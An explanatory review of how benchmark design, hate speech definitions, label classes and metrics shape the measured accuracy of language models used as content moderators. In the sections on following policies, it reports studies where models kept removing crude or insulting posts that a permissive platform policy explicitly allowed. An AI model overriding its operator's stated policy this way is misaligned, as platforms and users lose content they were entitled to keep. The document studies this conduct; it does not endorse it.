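# Testing language models as content moderators: how benchmark design shapes measured accuracy on hate speech and toxicity

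## What moderation models do and how they are tested

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, now do part of that work. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labeled texts, by comparing a model's answers with the labels. A model's score varies a great deal with the benchmark. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on four hate speech benchmarks. Its macro-F1 scores, which can run from 0 to a best possible 1, ranged from .68 to .98.

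Annotators, who are people or sometimes models, read and label each text in a benchmark. The reference label, often called the gold label, is the one the benchmark treats as correct. A model's score therefore measures its agreement with particular annotators, and depends on the instructions they followed and the texts they labeled.

Platforms automated some moderation well before language models, using spam filters and keyword blacklists. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of trained classifiers to around 2016. The digital-rights organisation EFF says automation expanded greatly in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators while social media use rose, and describes automated moderation in 2026 as a permanent feature of the platforms. Language models have sped up this shift. Meta, for example, uses them for second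 opinions on some content.

Research on moderation models uses several overlapping terms for what the models look for. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic group, or at someone for belonging to one. Offensive language contains words that many people find insulting, but it need not attack anyone for their group. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of people quoting rap lyrics. Toxicity is broader still. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive somebody out of a conversation. "You make me sick", said to one person, could well count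 as toxic, but *HateCheck* labels it non-hateful because it does not attack the person as a member of a group.

### Kinds of system

A general language model needs no special training for moderation, only a prompt that sets out the task and includes the text to judge. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, used this approach for 95 Reddit communities. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, a community's description and numbered rules, followed by a comment. They asked for a yes or no on removal, a rating from 1 to 5 of how badly the comment broke the rules, the rules it broke and an explanation. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a definition, a question and the permitted answers, and asked for only one label.

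A policy-conditioned model is trained to apply whatever written moderation policy it receives with the text. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe one with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They designed its training to teach the model to interpret policies rather than memorise one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two larger models for the same purpose. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the approach "bring-your-own-policy", meaning that the platform supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds. The "structured decision models" that Paschalides and colleagues tested, including the commercial system Jev, are similar. They accept criteria in ordinary language and pick from a fixed list of answers, with a score for each.

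A dedicated moderation service is a classifier that one company runs and others query over the internet. The best known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which Kumar and colleagues call the de facto classifier for toxic content. Perspective returns a score for each comment. Customers choose the score at which to remove a comment, but they don't control the definition behind the score. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

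The older kind of system is a classifier that learns from labelled examples alone, without being given a definition. Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the words and short word sequences in tweets, along with parts of speech, readability and a few other features. Such a classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training data, so a new policy requires new labels and retraining. It also performs poorly on unfamiliar data. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, two trained classifiers lost up to 54 points of macro-F1 (hundredths on the 0-to-1 scale) on datasets they had not been trained on.

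### Making a benchmark

*HateXplain*, a widely used collection of social media posts, illustrates the usual steps in making such a collection and how much discretion each step leaves. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) first searched Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation, for posts containing words from a list merged from earlier hate speech studies. They removed reposts and duplicates. They also removed posts with links, pictures or videos, because annotators might not be able to see the linked or attached material. Searching with a word list finds many posts with slurs and tends to miss hate speech without them, so a model that relies on slurs will score higher on such a collection than on one gathered another way.

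Mathew and colleagues then wrote guidelines that defined three classes, hateful, offensive and normal, with examples of each. With only two classes, annotators would have had to put the 5,480 posts they labelled offensive into one or the other, and every model's score would have changed. Changing the definition of "hateful" also moves posts between classes and changes scores, but this is harder to notice.

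Mathew and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted only workers with 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%, then gave them a trial of 20 posts. Of the 621 people who took the trial, 253 went on to the main task. The researchers wanted people who could classify accurately, which at this stage presumably meant people whose judgments matched the researchers' own.

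Three annotators labelled each post in HateXplain, and the benchmark uses their majority vote as the reference label. On 919 of the 20,148 posts (4.6%), the annotators picked three different classes, and the researchers excluded those posts from their analysis. A post with two votes for hateful and one for normal received the same label as a post that all three called hateful. The choice of aggregation rule can change how many posts count as hate speech. Of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, a majority of annotators called 5% hate speech, but all annotators agreed on that label for only 1.3%.

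In the last step, scoring, researchers run a model on texts held back for testing and compare its answers with the reference labels. Here too, benchmark users can choose which classes to score. Mathew and colleagues scored models on all three classes. Paschalides and colleagues used the same collection but, for their main comparison, merged offensive and normal posts into "non-hate". Only the original scoring penalizes a model for labeling offensive posts as normal.

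### The metrics

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 texts, of which 50 carry the reference label "hateful", so the prevalence (the share of hateful texts) is 5%. A model flags 60 texts, with the following invented results.

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the model and the label agree, which here is (30 + 920) ÷ 1,000, or 95%. A program that flags nothing would also be 95% accurate, even though it would miss all 50 hateful texts, because it would be right on the other 950.

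Precision and recall distinguish the two. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are labelled hateful, here 30 ÷ 60 = .50. Recall is the share of texts labelled hateful that the model flags, 30 ÷ 50 = .60. A model can raise either measure while lowering the other. For example, a model that flagged all 1,000 texts would have perfect recall but a precision of .05.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. It is .55 for the model in the table and about .10 for the program that flags everything. For the non-hateful class, where "not flagged" is the answer of interest, the model's precision is 920 ÷ 940, its recall is 920 ÷ 950, and its F1 is about .97. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, (.55 + .97) ÷ 2 = .76. Each class counts equally however few texts it has, so failure on a rare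 class lowers the score. Paschalides and colleagues chose macro-F1 for that reason, since the share of hateful texts in their test sets ranged from 24% to 69%.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance. The model flags 6% of the texts and the labels mark 5% as hateful. If the flags and labels were unrelated, they would still agree on .06 × .05 + .94 × .95 = .896 of the texts. Kappa divides the observed agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (.95 − .896) ÷ (1 − .896) = .52. Researchers also use kappa and related coefficients to measure agreement among annotators. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of .46 for HateXplain, while Röttger and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of .93 for the much plainer sentences of HateCheck.

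| Metric | Model in the example | Program that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .95 | .95 |
| Precision | .50 | undefined |
| Recall | .60 | 0 |
| F1, hateful class | .55 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | .76 | .49 |
| Kappa | .52 | 0 |

ROC AUC is calculated from the model's scores rather than its decisions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. If the model flags every text that scores above a threshold, the table shows that 27,600 pairs are in the right order and 600 are in the wrong order, but the order of the rest is unknown. The ROC AUC could therefore be anywhere from .58 to .99. Borkan and colleagues favour this metric because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. However, a high ROC AUC does not guarantee good decisions, since a model may rank texts almost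 perfectly and still flag nothing if its threshold is too high.

Real results show the same effects as the invented ones. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall F1 of .90, but on hate speech its precision was .44 and its recall .61. In Kumar and colleagues' Reddit tests, GPT-3.5 had a median precision of 83% and a median recall of 40%. When it recommended removal, it usually agreed with the human moderators, but it missed more than half of what they had removed.

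Whether that is acceptable depends on the model's job. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) list several jobs a language model could do in a review queue at a company like Google, where they work. A model that filters out harmless material before people see the queue needs high recall so that it doesn't remove violations. It also needs high specificity, the share of harmless texts it correctly identifies as harmless (920 ÷ 950 in the example), or it won't save reviewers time. A model that sends urgent cases straight to enforcement needs both high precision and high recall. If it decides alone, it should ideally do better than human raters on both. Thomas and colleagues also describe a model that double-checks human verdicts and one that highlights the passages a rater should look at.

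### Datasets that recur

Much of the evidence on moderation models comes from a few datasets. The oldest one relevant here, by Davidson and colleagues, contains 24,802 tweets with terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. Crowd workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither.

Civil Comments, which Borkan and colleagues released with toxicity ratings, is far larger, with about 1.8 million comments. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), they come from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and up to ten annotators rated most of them. The dataset stores the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. Turning this soft label into a yes or no requires choosing a cut-off.

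The Measuring Hate Speech corpus gives each comment a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no label. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 annotators answer ten questions about comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, 50,070 in all. A statistical model combines the answers into the score and adjusts for how severely each annotator tends to rate. *Rating the Raters* (2026) notes that 70 of the comments have more than 200 annotations each.

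The other two datasets consist of texts that people wrote specifically for them. For the Dynamically Generated dataset, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (*Learning from the Worst*, 2020) employed 20 trained annotators to write texts that would fool a classifier, and retrained the classifier after each of four rounds. From the second round on, half of the texts are copies of other texts with small edits meant to reverse the label, such as replacing "black people" with "the local council". HateCheck consists of 29 functional tests, each a group of short written cases that test one ability, such as recognising a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it. Röttger and colleagues produced most of the cases by inserting the names of seven protected groups into templates.

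The share of hateful or toxic texts differs so much between these datasets that the same accuracy means something different on each. The last column below gives the accuracy of a program that flags nothing.

| Dataset | Texts | Labelled hateful or toxic | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | 24,802 | 5% | 95% |
| Civil Comments | about 1.8 million | 8% | 92% |
| Measuring Hate Speech (test set of Paschalides and colleagues) | 3,203 | 24% | 76% |
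| HateXplain (offensive counted as not hateful) | 19,229 | 31% | 69% |
| Dynamically Generated | 41,255 | 54% | 46% |
| HateCheck | 3,728 | 69% | 31% |

Macro-F1 is harder to inflate this way, but it also needs a baseline. Paschalides and colleagues calculate that labeling every Measuring Hate Speech comment non-hateful gives a macro-F1 of .431. One small model in their study scored only .220 because it labeled nearly every comment hateful.

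## Choosing the definition of hate speech

A benchmark's definition of hate speech determines which texts a model should flag, so changing the definition can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful under a definition that protects every racial and gender group, and a model that flags exactly those 100 has a perfect score. If 20 of them attack men or white people, and the benchmark's makers switch to a definition that no longer protects those groups, the model's precision falls to .80 and its macro-F1 to .94.

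### Where definitions differ

Paschalides and colleagues compared the definitions behind their four test sets. The table condenses their comparison.

| | Dynamically Generated | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain (stand-in definition) | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | Vulnerable or marginalised groups | Any person or group, for innate characteristics | Any social group or its members | Protected groups and their members |
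| Men and white people | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Conduct | Contempt, subtle hostility, dehumanisation, threats, support for hateful organisations or acts | Hostile or malicious language driven by prejudice | Hatred, or intent to demean, humiliate or insult | Abuse |
| Author's stance | Must be intentional; reporting or rejecting hate does not count | Not stated | Depends on context; quoted lyrics and in-group usage are not automatically hateful | Counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs do not count |

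*DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example "White men are trash", which is hate speech under the Measuring Hate Speech definition but not under the Dynamically Generated one. Contempt for poor people counts as hate speech in the Dynamically Generated dataset, whose open-ended list of identities includes class, but HateCheck takes its protected groups from UK law, which does not include class. Praise for a violent racist organisation counts in the Dynamically Generated dataset even if the post names no victim, while the other three definitions require a target.

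When a dataset's definition of hate speech is unclear, researchers can attach different definitions to the same labels, as Paschalides and colleagues and Khurana and colleagues did with two datasets. The annotation instructions for HateXplain are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues substituted the definition from Davidson and colleagues, whose three classes HateXplain adopts. Khurana and colleagues used HateXplain's list of target groups. Since the list includes men, Caucasians and heterosexuals, they inferred that attacks on dominant groups count as hate speech. For Measuring Hate Speech, Paschalides and colleagues used the survey question that annotators answered, while Khurana and colleagues used a longer passage from the paper introducing the corpus, which explicitly covers dominant groups.

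Definitions also vary outside research datasets. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti et al., 2024) collects 493 definitions from laws, Wikipedia, dictionaries, research papers and platform policies. Of these, 278 are translations of policies from nine companies, so the total overstates the variety. Three annotators marked which components each definition contained, such as a target group or a kind of harm. Religion, race, ethnicity and nationality were the most frequent targets overall. Gender and sexual orientation were among the five most common components in Wikipedia articles and research papers, but not in laws.

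Researchers often borrow a definition instead of writing one for the people whose posts they study. Of 30 research papers that Korre and colleagues examined, 17 took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform policy. One dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic used a definition from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. That definition covers gender and sexual orientation, but the laws that Korre and colleagues collected from Syria, Jordan and Israel do not. A model that matches the dataset's labels well could therefore still be a poor guide to what is illegal in any of the three countries.

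### One view or many

Two datasets can define hate speech in similar words but give their annotators different tasks. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines from descriptive ones. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one specified view, regardless of their own. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own judgment, so that the dataset records the range of views among them.

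How to interpret disagreement over a label depends on whether the definition is prescriptive or descriptive. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, write prescriptive definitions for Cisco. They treat disagreement mainly as a sign that a definition has a gap, and add a rule in response. In a descriptive dataset, the same disagreement is a finding about the annotators, which a new rule would erase.

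The Dynamically Generated dataset is close to the prescriptive end, since its annotators had detailed guidelines, including a list of groups to leave out. Measuring Hate Speech leaves more to its annotators. Its survey gives them a short definition and the answers "yes", "no" and "unclear", and they must decide for themselves what counts as malicious or driven by prejudice. Paschalides and colleagues score a model on those comments against a majority opinion, so a model could apply the short definition sensibly and still be marked wrong.

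### From the definition to the labels

A dataset may not fully reflect the definition of hate speech it was built on, even if that definition is clear and prescriptive. Annotators can misread the definition, and the collected texts may include few examples of something it covers. Khurana and colleagues devised a procedure, DefVerify, to find out how much of a definition a model learns from the labels.

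They first break the definition into aspects: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, how a text refers to the group (by a plain name, a stereotype or a slur), and what the text might incite. They then record whether the definition includes, excludes or does not mention each aspect. The Davidson definition, for example, includes incitement to violence but does not specify which groups are covered.

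The next step is to train a classifier on the dataset and test it on HateCheck, whose short test cases make failures easy to interpret. Khurana and colleagues tagged each case with its aspects and added cases about men and white people, along with offensive sentences that are not hate speech. They could then adjust the correct answers to fit each dataset's definition. They expected the classifier to reach at least 80% accuracy on any aspect the definition covers, because the cases are so simple.

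When a classifier fails on an aspect, the researchers' last step is to search its training data for words connected with that aspect. They count the labels annotators gave to texts containing those words and check whether similar texts received the same label.

Khurana and colleagues applied the procedure to six English datasets, with two small classifiers of 110 and 125 million parameters. Most scored reasonably on their own datasets' test sets, with macro-F1 roughly between .68 and .83. On the diagnostic cases they did much worse:

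| Training data | Result on HateCheck | What the training data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamically Generated | Good on most aspects, but flagged attacks on white people, whom the definition excludes | Of the texts mentioning "white", 746 were labelled hateful and 394 not; many expressed white superiority |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Missed much hate against the listed groups, including men | Of 528 texts mentioning men, 120 were labelled hateful; similar insults had different labels |
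| Talat and Hovy (racist and sexist tweets) | Rightly ignored groups outside its scope, but did badly on racism and sexism | The word "black" appeared in only 64 texts, 11 of them labelled racist |
| HateXplain | Missed most hate, whether or not the definition covered it | No search reported |
| Davidson | Good on incitement to violence, middling on insults and incitement to hatred | No search reported |
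| Founta (nearly 100,000 tweets) | Middling on insults and incitement to hatred, with many false alarms | No search reported |

Models didn't transfer better between datasets with similar definitions, either. The classifier trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset did best on other datasets, recognising 90% of the hateful texts in Davidson's test set and 95% of those in HateXplain's. Khurana and colleagues credit its large, balanced training set and the fact that annotators wrote the texts to fool a classifier. The dataset also shares some authors with HateCheck, though few texts appear in both.

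These classifiers learned from labels alone, without a definition, so we can infer little from their error rates about a language model that receives the definition in its prompt. For example, there is no reason to expect a prompted model to reproduce the association between "white" and hatred in one dataset. Khurana and colleagues deliberately left prompted models out, partly because nobody outside the companies that built them knows what data many of them were trained on.

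The problems in the labels also affect the measured accuracy of prompted models, because these models are scored against the same labels. Khurana and colleagues found three comments in Measuring Hate Speech that called men trash, one labeled "hateful" and two labeled "not hateful". A prompted model that treats all three alike will be scored wrong on at least one. The diagnostic method also works on prompted models, since anyone can run the tagged HateCheck cases on one and see which parts of a definition it misses.

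### Giving the model the definition

Paschalides and colleagues tested ten models without training them for the task, although they could not rule out that the datasets were in some models' training data. Six were structured decision models such as Jev. The others were the policy-conditioned model CoPE; BART, an older model that scores whether a text implies a given statement; and two commercial OpenAI language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. The scores below are macro-F1 for classifying text as hate or non-hate, with the dataset's definition and detailed criteria in the prompt.

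| Model | HateCheck | Dynamically Generated | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | .976 | .897 | .776 | .682 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .974 | .858 | .677 | .691 |
| Jev | .960 | .826 | .738 | .691 |
| CoPE | .936 | .826 | .641 | .676 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B | .782 | .674 | .688 | .719 |
| Bespoke-Nimble | .780 | .740 | .518 | .584 |
| Decider | .730 | .586 | .677 | .801 |
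| Laya | .701 | .655 | .733 | .695 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B | .483 | .479 | .416 | .220 |
| BART | .407 | .355 | .237 | .196 |

No model has the best score on every dataset. GPT-6 Sol has the best score on three, but on Measuring Hate Speech it scores 12 points lower than Decider, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters. Someone who tested only on HateCheck would rank Decider seventh. The three-class version of HateXplain is harder for every model.

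HateCheck's definition is much more explicit than the one for Measuring Hate Speech, which may help explain why Sol scored .976 on the first and .682 on the second. But the datasets also differ in their texts, their annotators and their share of hateful material. People wrote HateCheck's cases to fit a definition, whereas the comments in Measuring Hate Speech came from social media. These differences could also lower a score. Random labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because DistilBERT, a small classifier trained on each dataset's own labels, reached a macro-F1 of .80 to .82. The labels in Measuring Hate Speech evidently follow patterns that a model can learn from examples but that Sol did not get from the written criteria.

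A better way to isolate the definition's effect is to keep the model and texts fixed. Paschalides and colleagues ran the six decision models and CoPE twice on each dataset, once with a prompt that only asked for a hate speech classification and once with a prompt that also included the dataset's definition and a description of each label. They did not run this comparison for the two commercial models.

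Of the 28 comparisons, 8 showed a statistically significant gain from the definition, 8 showed a significant loss, and 12 were inconclusive. The definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the decision models' answers, but many of these changes cancelled out.

| Model and dataset | Answers changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B, HateXplain | 27.9% | 22.4% | 5.5% | +19.7 |
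| SemIf with Qwen3.5-4B, Dynamically Generated | 20.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | −7.2 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B, Dynamically Generated | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| CoPE, HateCheck | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | −2.1 |
| Jev, HateCheck | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | +0.1 |

In the third row, the definition lowered the model's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points but slightly raised macro-F1, because the errors were distributed differently across the two classes. A platform looking only at macro-F1 would see almost no change, even though nearly one in five decisions had changed.

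The gains are weak evidence that a model applied the right definition. In an early experiment, Paschalides and colleagues used the same generic definition, which they had written themselves, for every dataset. On HateXplain, it raised scores more than the definition chosen for that dataset. The smaller SemIf model gained 23.6 points with the generic definition, and Jev gained 5.3, compared with 3.9 with the chosen one. These models may have benefited from a reminder that insults and profanity alone are not hate speech, which almost any careful definition would provide. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance.

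Other studies have also found that more detailed definitions do not always produce a better match. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) built a taxonomy of hate speech definitions and tested how definitions affect language models' classifications. According to Paschalides and colleagues, they found that more specific definitions do not consistently help. Korre and colleagues compared three definitions on 500 posts from Gab. Llama 3 reached an F1 of .78 with the most detailed definition, from the Macedonian Wikipedia, and .70 or less with the other two. Mistral, another small model, had its lowest F1, .53, with the most detailed definition.

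The same researchers also tested Llama 3 with the definitions from their Levantine Arabic case. The model's F1 was .74 with Syria's definition, which mentions only race, and .32 with the much broader American one. It marked far fewer posts as hateful with the American definition, although a broader definition should have led it to flag more. The American definition's wording evidently affected the model in ways that can't be predicted from the groups it covers.

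Splitting a definition into separate questions worsened results more often than it improved them when Paschalides and colleagues tested it. They asked models, for example, whether a text targeted a protected group and whether it was abusive, then combined the answers with a fixed rule. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this significantly improved 6 of 30 results and worsened 11. On HateCheck, it improved none of 10 and worsened 3. Decider's recall there fell from .76 to .17, since a single wrong "no" was enough to clear a hateful text. A reviewer can still see from the separate answers which criterion settled a case, which may justify the method where people check the model's decisions.

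### Matching the labels and following the policy

All these scores measure agreement with labels, which is different from how well a model follows a moderation policy's instructions. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks an insult to white people as hateful in the Dynamically Generated set. A model that follows the dataset's definition will lose a point, while one that relies on its own idea of hate speech may gain one.

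A model can also agree with most of a new policy's labels without adapting to the policy at all. If a platform relabels 1,000 posts under a new policy and only 50 labels change, a model that still gives every post its old label will be 95% accurate against the new labels, but wrong on all 50 posts whose labels changed. Testing whether a model follows a policy therefore requires changing the policy and measuring accuracy on the posts whose labels should change.

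Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, labelled the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, each for an imagined setting. They told models that anything not explicitly forbidden was allowed. They tested more than 20 models, but the ranges below cover only the six with a detailed breakdown, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini.

| Setting | Forbidden | F1 of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | General insults, immoral behaviour, hate based on nationality or sexual orientation | .76–.78 |
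| News livestream comments | Hate based on nationality, sexual orientation or religion; class discrimination; immoral behaviour | .54–.63 |
| Esports live chat | Hate based on sexual orientation or religion, insults based on gender, disability discrimination | .44–.57 |
| Coding discussion | Prejudice based on gender or nationality, insults about appearance, general hate | .42–.48 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that models struggle to set aside their safety training when a rule permits offensive language. Some individual answers support this. Under rules that allowed insults, for example, GPT-4o mini flagged a post containing a sexist insult and explained that insults were not permitted. GPT-4.1's precision was .72 on the shopping rules but only .51 on the esports rules, which allow much trash talk.

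Part of the drop is probably because violations are less common under the other rules. General insults were the most common type of violation, present in 591 of the 2,000 texts, and only the shopping rules forbid them. F1 tends to be higher when violations are common. For example, a program that flags every text has an F1 of .67 if half the texts break the rules, but .33 if a fifth do. The scores in the table are not enough to separate this effect from a failure to follow the rules.

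The results also call for caution because three of the six language models that Dong and colleagues tested had done most of the labelling, with people deciding the cases on which all three disagreed. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may adapt better. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the six models' average F1 by .03, and by .07 on the coding rules, so part of the difficulty was understanding what the rules meant.

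A more direct test measures how often a new policy reverses a model's earlier decision. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) applies this test to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 500 tweets from Davidson's dataset. Each model first decided whether to remove or allow each tweet without a policy, then was given a permissive policy under which only explicit dehumanisation justified removal. Llama reversed 51% of its earlier removals and Mistral reversed 73%. The paper calls the removals that were not reversed "alignment inertia".

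These totals exaggerate the problem because they include tweets labelled as hate speech, which should be removed under either policy according to the researchers' answer key. The tweets labelled offensive are a better test, since the permissive policy should allow them. Llama reversed 67% of its removals in that group and Mistral 82%, so 33% and 18% of those removals remained despite an explicit instruction to leave crude or insulting content up.

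The results for a strict policy, which called for removing anything offensive, need the same correction. Under this policy, Llama removed 48% of the tweets it had first allowed. But many of those tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, so allowing them was still correct. Counting only the offensive ones, Llama removed 88%. When Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of the strict policy, its overall rate of reversal fell to 21%, which they describe as a worsening. The rate fell mainly because the model kept allowing tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive, in line with its training examples. After these corrections, the results are still fair evidence that the two models did not readily follow a more permissive policy. Both models are old and small, however, and the no-policy prompt printed in the paper asks about a "health claim" even for the hate speech test, which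 may have distorted the models' initial decisions.

### Longer definitions

Most of these experiments use definitions of a paragraph or less. Berlin and Swanda argue that short definitions leave too many cases open, and that each model fills the gaps from its training. They propose instead a document of up to several hundred lines for each category, with required elements, a decision procedure, exceptions and worked examples. Language models help write it. When models from different companies disagree about a case, another model traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and proposes a change, which a person accepts or rejects.

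To test the approach, they had six models label 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, once with a paragraph and once with the full document. They compared five of the models with Claude Opus 4.6 and weighted the results to reflect ordinary traffic. Their headline finding is for harassment, where GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the paragraph and 0.4 with the document, a 57-fold reduction.

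The improvement was smaller for hate speech because the models disagreed less to begin with. GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed about whether a conversation contained hateful content in 12.1 of every 1,000 cases with the paragraph and 1.9 with the document. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2.5 and 1.7. Hateful conversations are rare in ordinary traffic, so even two disagreements per 1,000 could be a large share of them.

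The experiment shows that a detailed document makes strong models more consistent with each other. They are not necessarily more accurate, because they could all misread a rule in the same way. Some of the remaining disagreements came from ambiguity in the document, where a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use and different models cited different passages. The smallest general model, GPT-5.4 Nano, often reacted to harmful keywords and missed the exceptions that followed. Nearly all of its disagreements with Opus were over content that Nano flagged and Opus did not.

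### The case for policy-conditioned models

These findings matter for policy-conditioned models such as CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard. Such models are appealing in practice because a platform that changes its rules can edit a document instead of relabelling posts and retraining a classifier. CoPE was also trained to interpret policies, which should make it less dependent on one fixed definition of hate speech.

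In the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, CoPE came close to the commercial models on HateCheck and the Dynamically Generated texts, scoring .936 and .826, but fell behind the best decision models on the other two datasets. Supplying the definition lowered its macro-F1 by about two points on every dataset, although the researchers count a loss on only three of the four. They ran a compressed version of the model to fit their hardware, which may have reduced its accuracy.

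That result is a poor one for a model trained to follow policies, but it doesn't show that CoPE ignores them. The definitions were all fairly close to the ordinary meaning of hate speech, so a model that already used a sensible definition by default had little to gain from reading them. CoPE may also have followed a definition correctly in cases where the annotators had not.

In a different kind of test, Berlin and Swanda found that the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, when given the full documents, was about as consistent with Opus as much larger models were in most comparisons. On hateful content, the disagreements fell from 4.1 to 2.4 per 1,000 conversations. This supports the claim that a fairly small model can work through a long policy, at least when its writers have refined it using other models' disagreements.

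Neither test gives a policy-conditioned model two conflicting hate speech policies and checks its answers against human labels made under each policy. A platform could run such a test on its own posts, focusing on posts that its old and new rules treat differently. Paschalides and colleagues also advise platforms to validate any model on a sample labelled under their own policy, because a model's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another.

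## Choosing the classes

A benchmark needs a list of permitted answers as well as a definition, and that list determines which mistakes can lower a model's score. Suppose a platform removes hate speech and attaches a warning to other insults. A benchmark with only the classes "hateful" and "not hateful" can test the removals but not the warnings. A model that can't distinguish those other insults from harmless posts would score no lower, because both belong in "not hateful".

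| Classes | Useful for | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | One decision, such as whether to remove a post | Severity, and insults that fall short of hate speech |
| Hateful, offensive or normal | Platforms that treat insults and hate speech differently | Severity within each class |
| Several labels at once | Telling users which rules they broke, or sending violations to different teams | Severity |
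| Graded scale | Ordering a review queue, or applying different thresholds in different communities | Which rule a post broke |

### Where the offensive posts go

HateXplain has three classes because Mathew and colleagues objected to earlier datasets that didn't distinguish offensive language from hate speech. Anyone who turns the dataset into a yes-or-no benchmark has to decide which class the offensive posts belong in.

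The test set that Paschalides and colleagues used has 594 hateful, 548 offensive and 782 normal posts. They merged offensive with normal, which makes 31% of the posts positive. When Mathew and colleagues measured bias against particular groups, they instead merged hateful and offensive posts as "toxic", which makes 59% of the same test set positive.

Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol all three classes to choose from on a sample of 1,000 posts, 285 of them offensive. Sol labeled 42% of the offensive posts hateful and 14% normal. At that 42% rate, it would label about 230 of the full set's 548 offensive posts hateful. Those answers would be errors under the first merge and correct under the second.

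The effect on Sol's overall score can be estimated from its yes-or-no results. Under the first merge, its precision was .64 and its recall .78, so it flagged about 724 posts, of which 463 were hateful. The table shows the scores for the same flags under both merges, assuming that 230 of the other 261 posts were offensive.

| | Offensive merged with normal | Offensive merged with hateful |
|---|---|---|
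| Positive posts | 594 | 1,142 |
| Correct flags | 463 | 693 |
| False alarms | 261 | 31 |
| Missed posts | 131 | 449 |
| Precision | .64 | .96 |
| Recall | .78 | .61 |
| Macro-F1 | .77 | .75 |

Macro-F1 is almost the same in both columns, but Sol removes too many posts in the first and misses two in five of the posts it should flag in the second. Its recall would probably be higher in a real test of the second policy, because the prompt would include an instruction to flag offensive posts too.

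The choice of merge can also change which model ranks higher. Under the first merge, GPT-5.6 Luna had a recall of .94 and a precision of .49, which means about 580 false alarms, and its macro-F1 was ten points below Sol's. If more than about 350 of those false alarms were offensive posts, Luna would score higher than Sol under the second merge.

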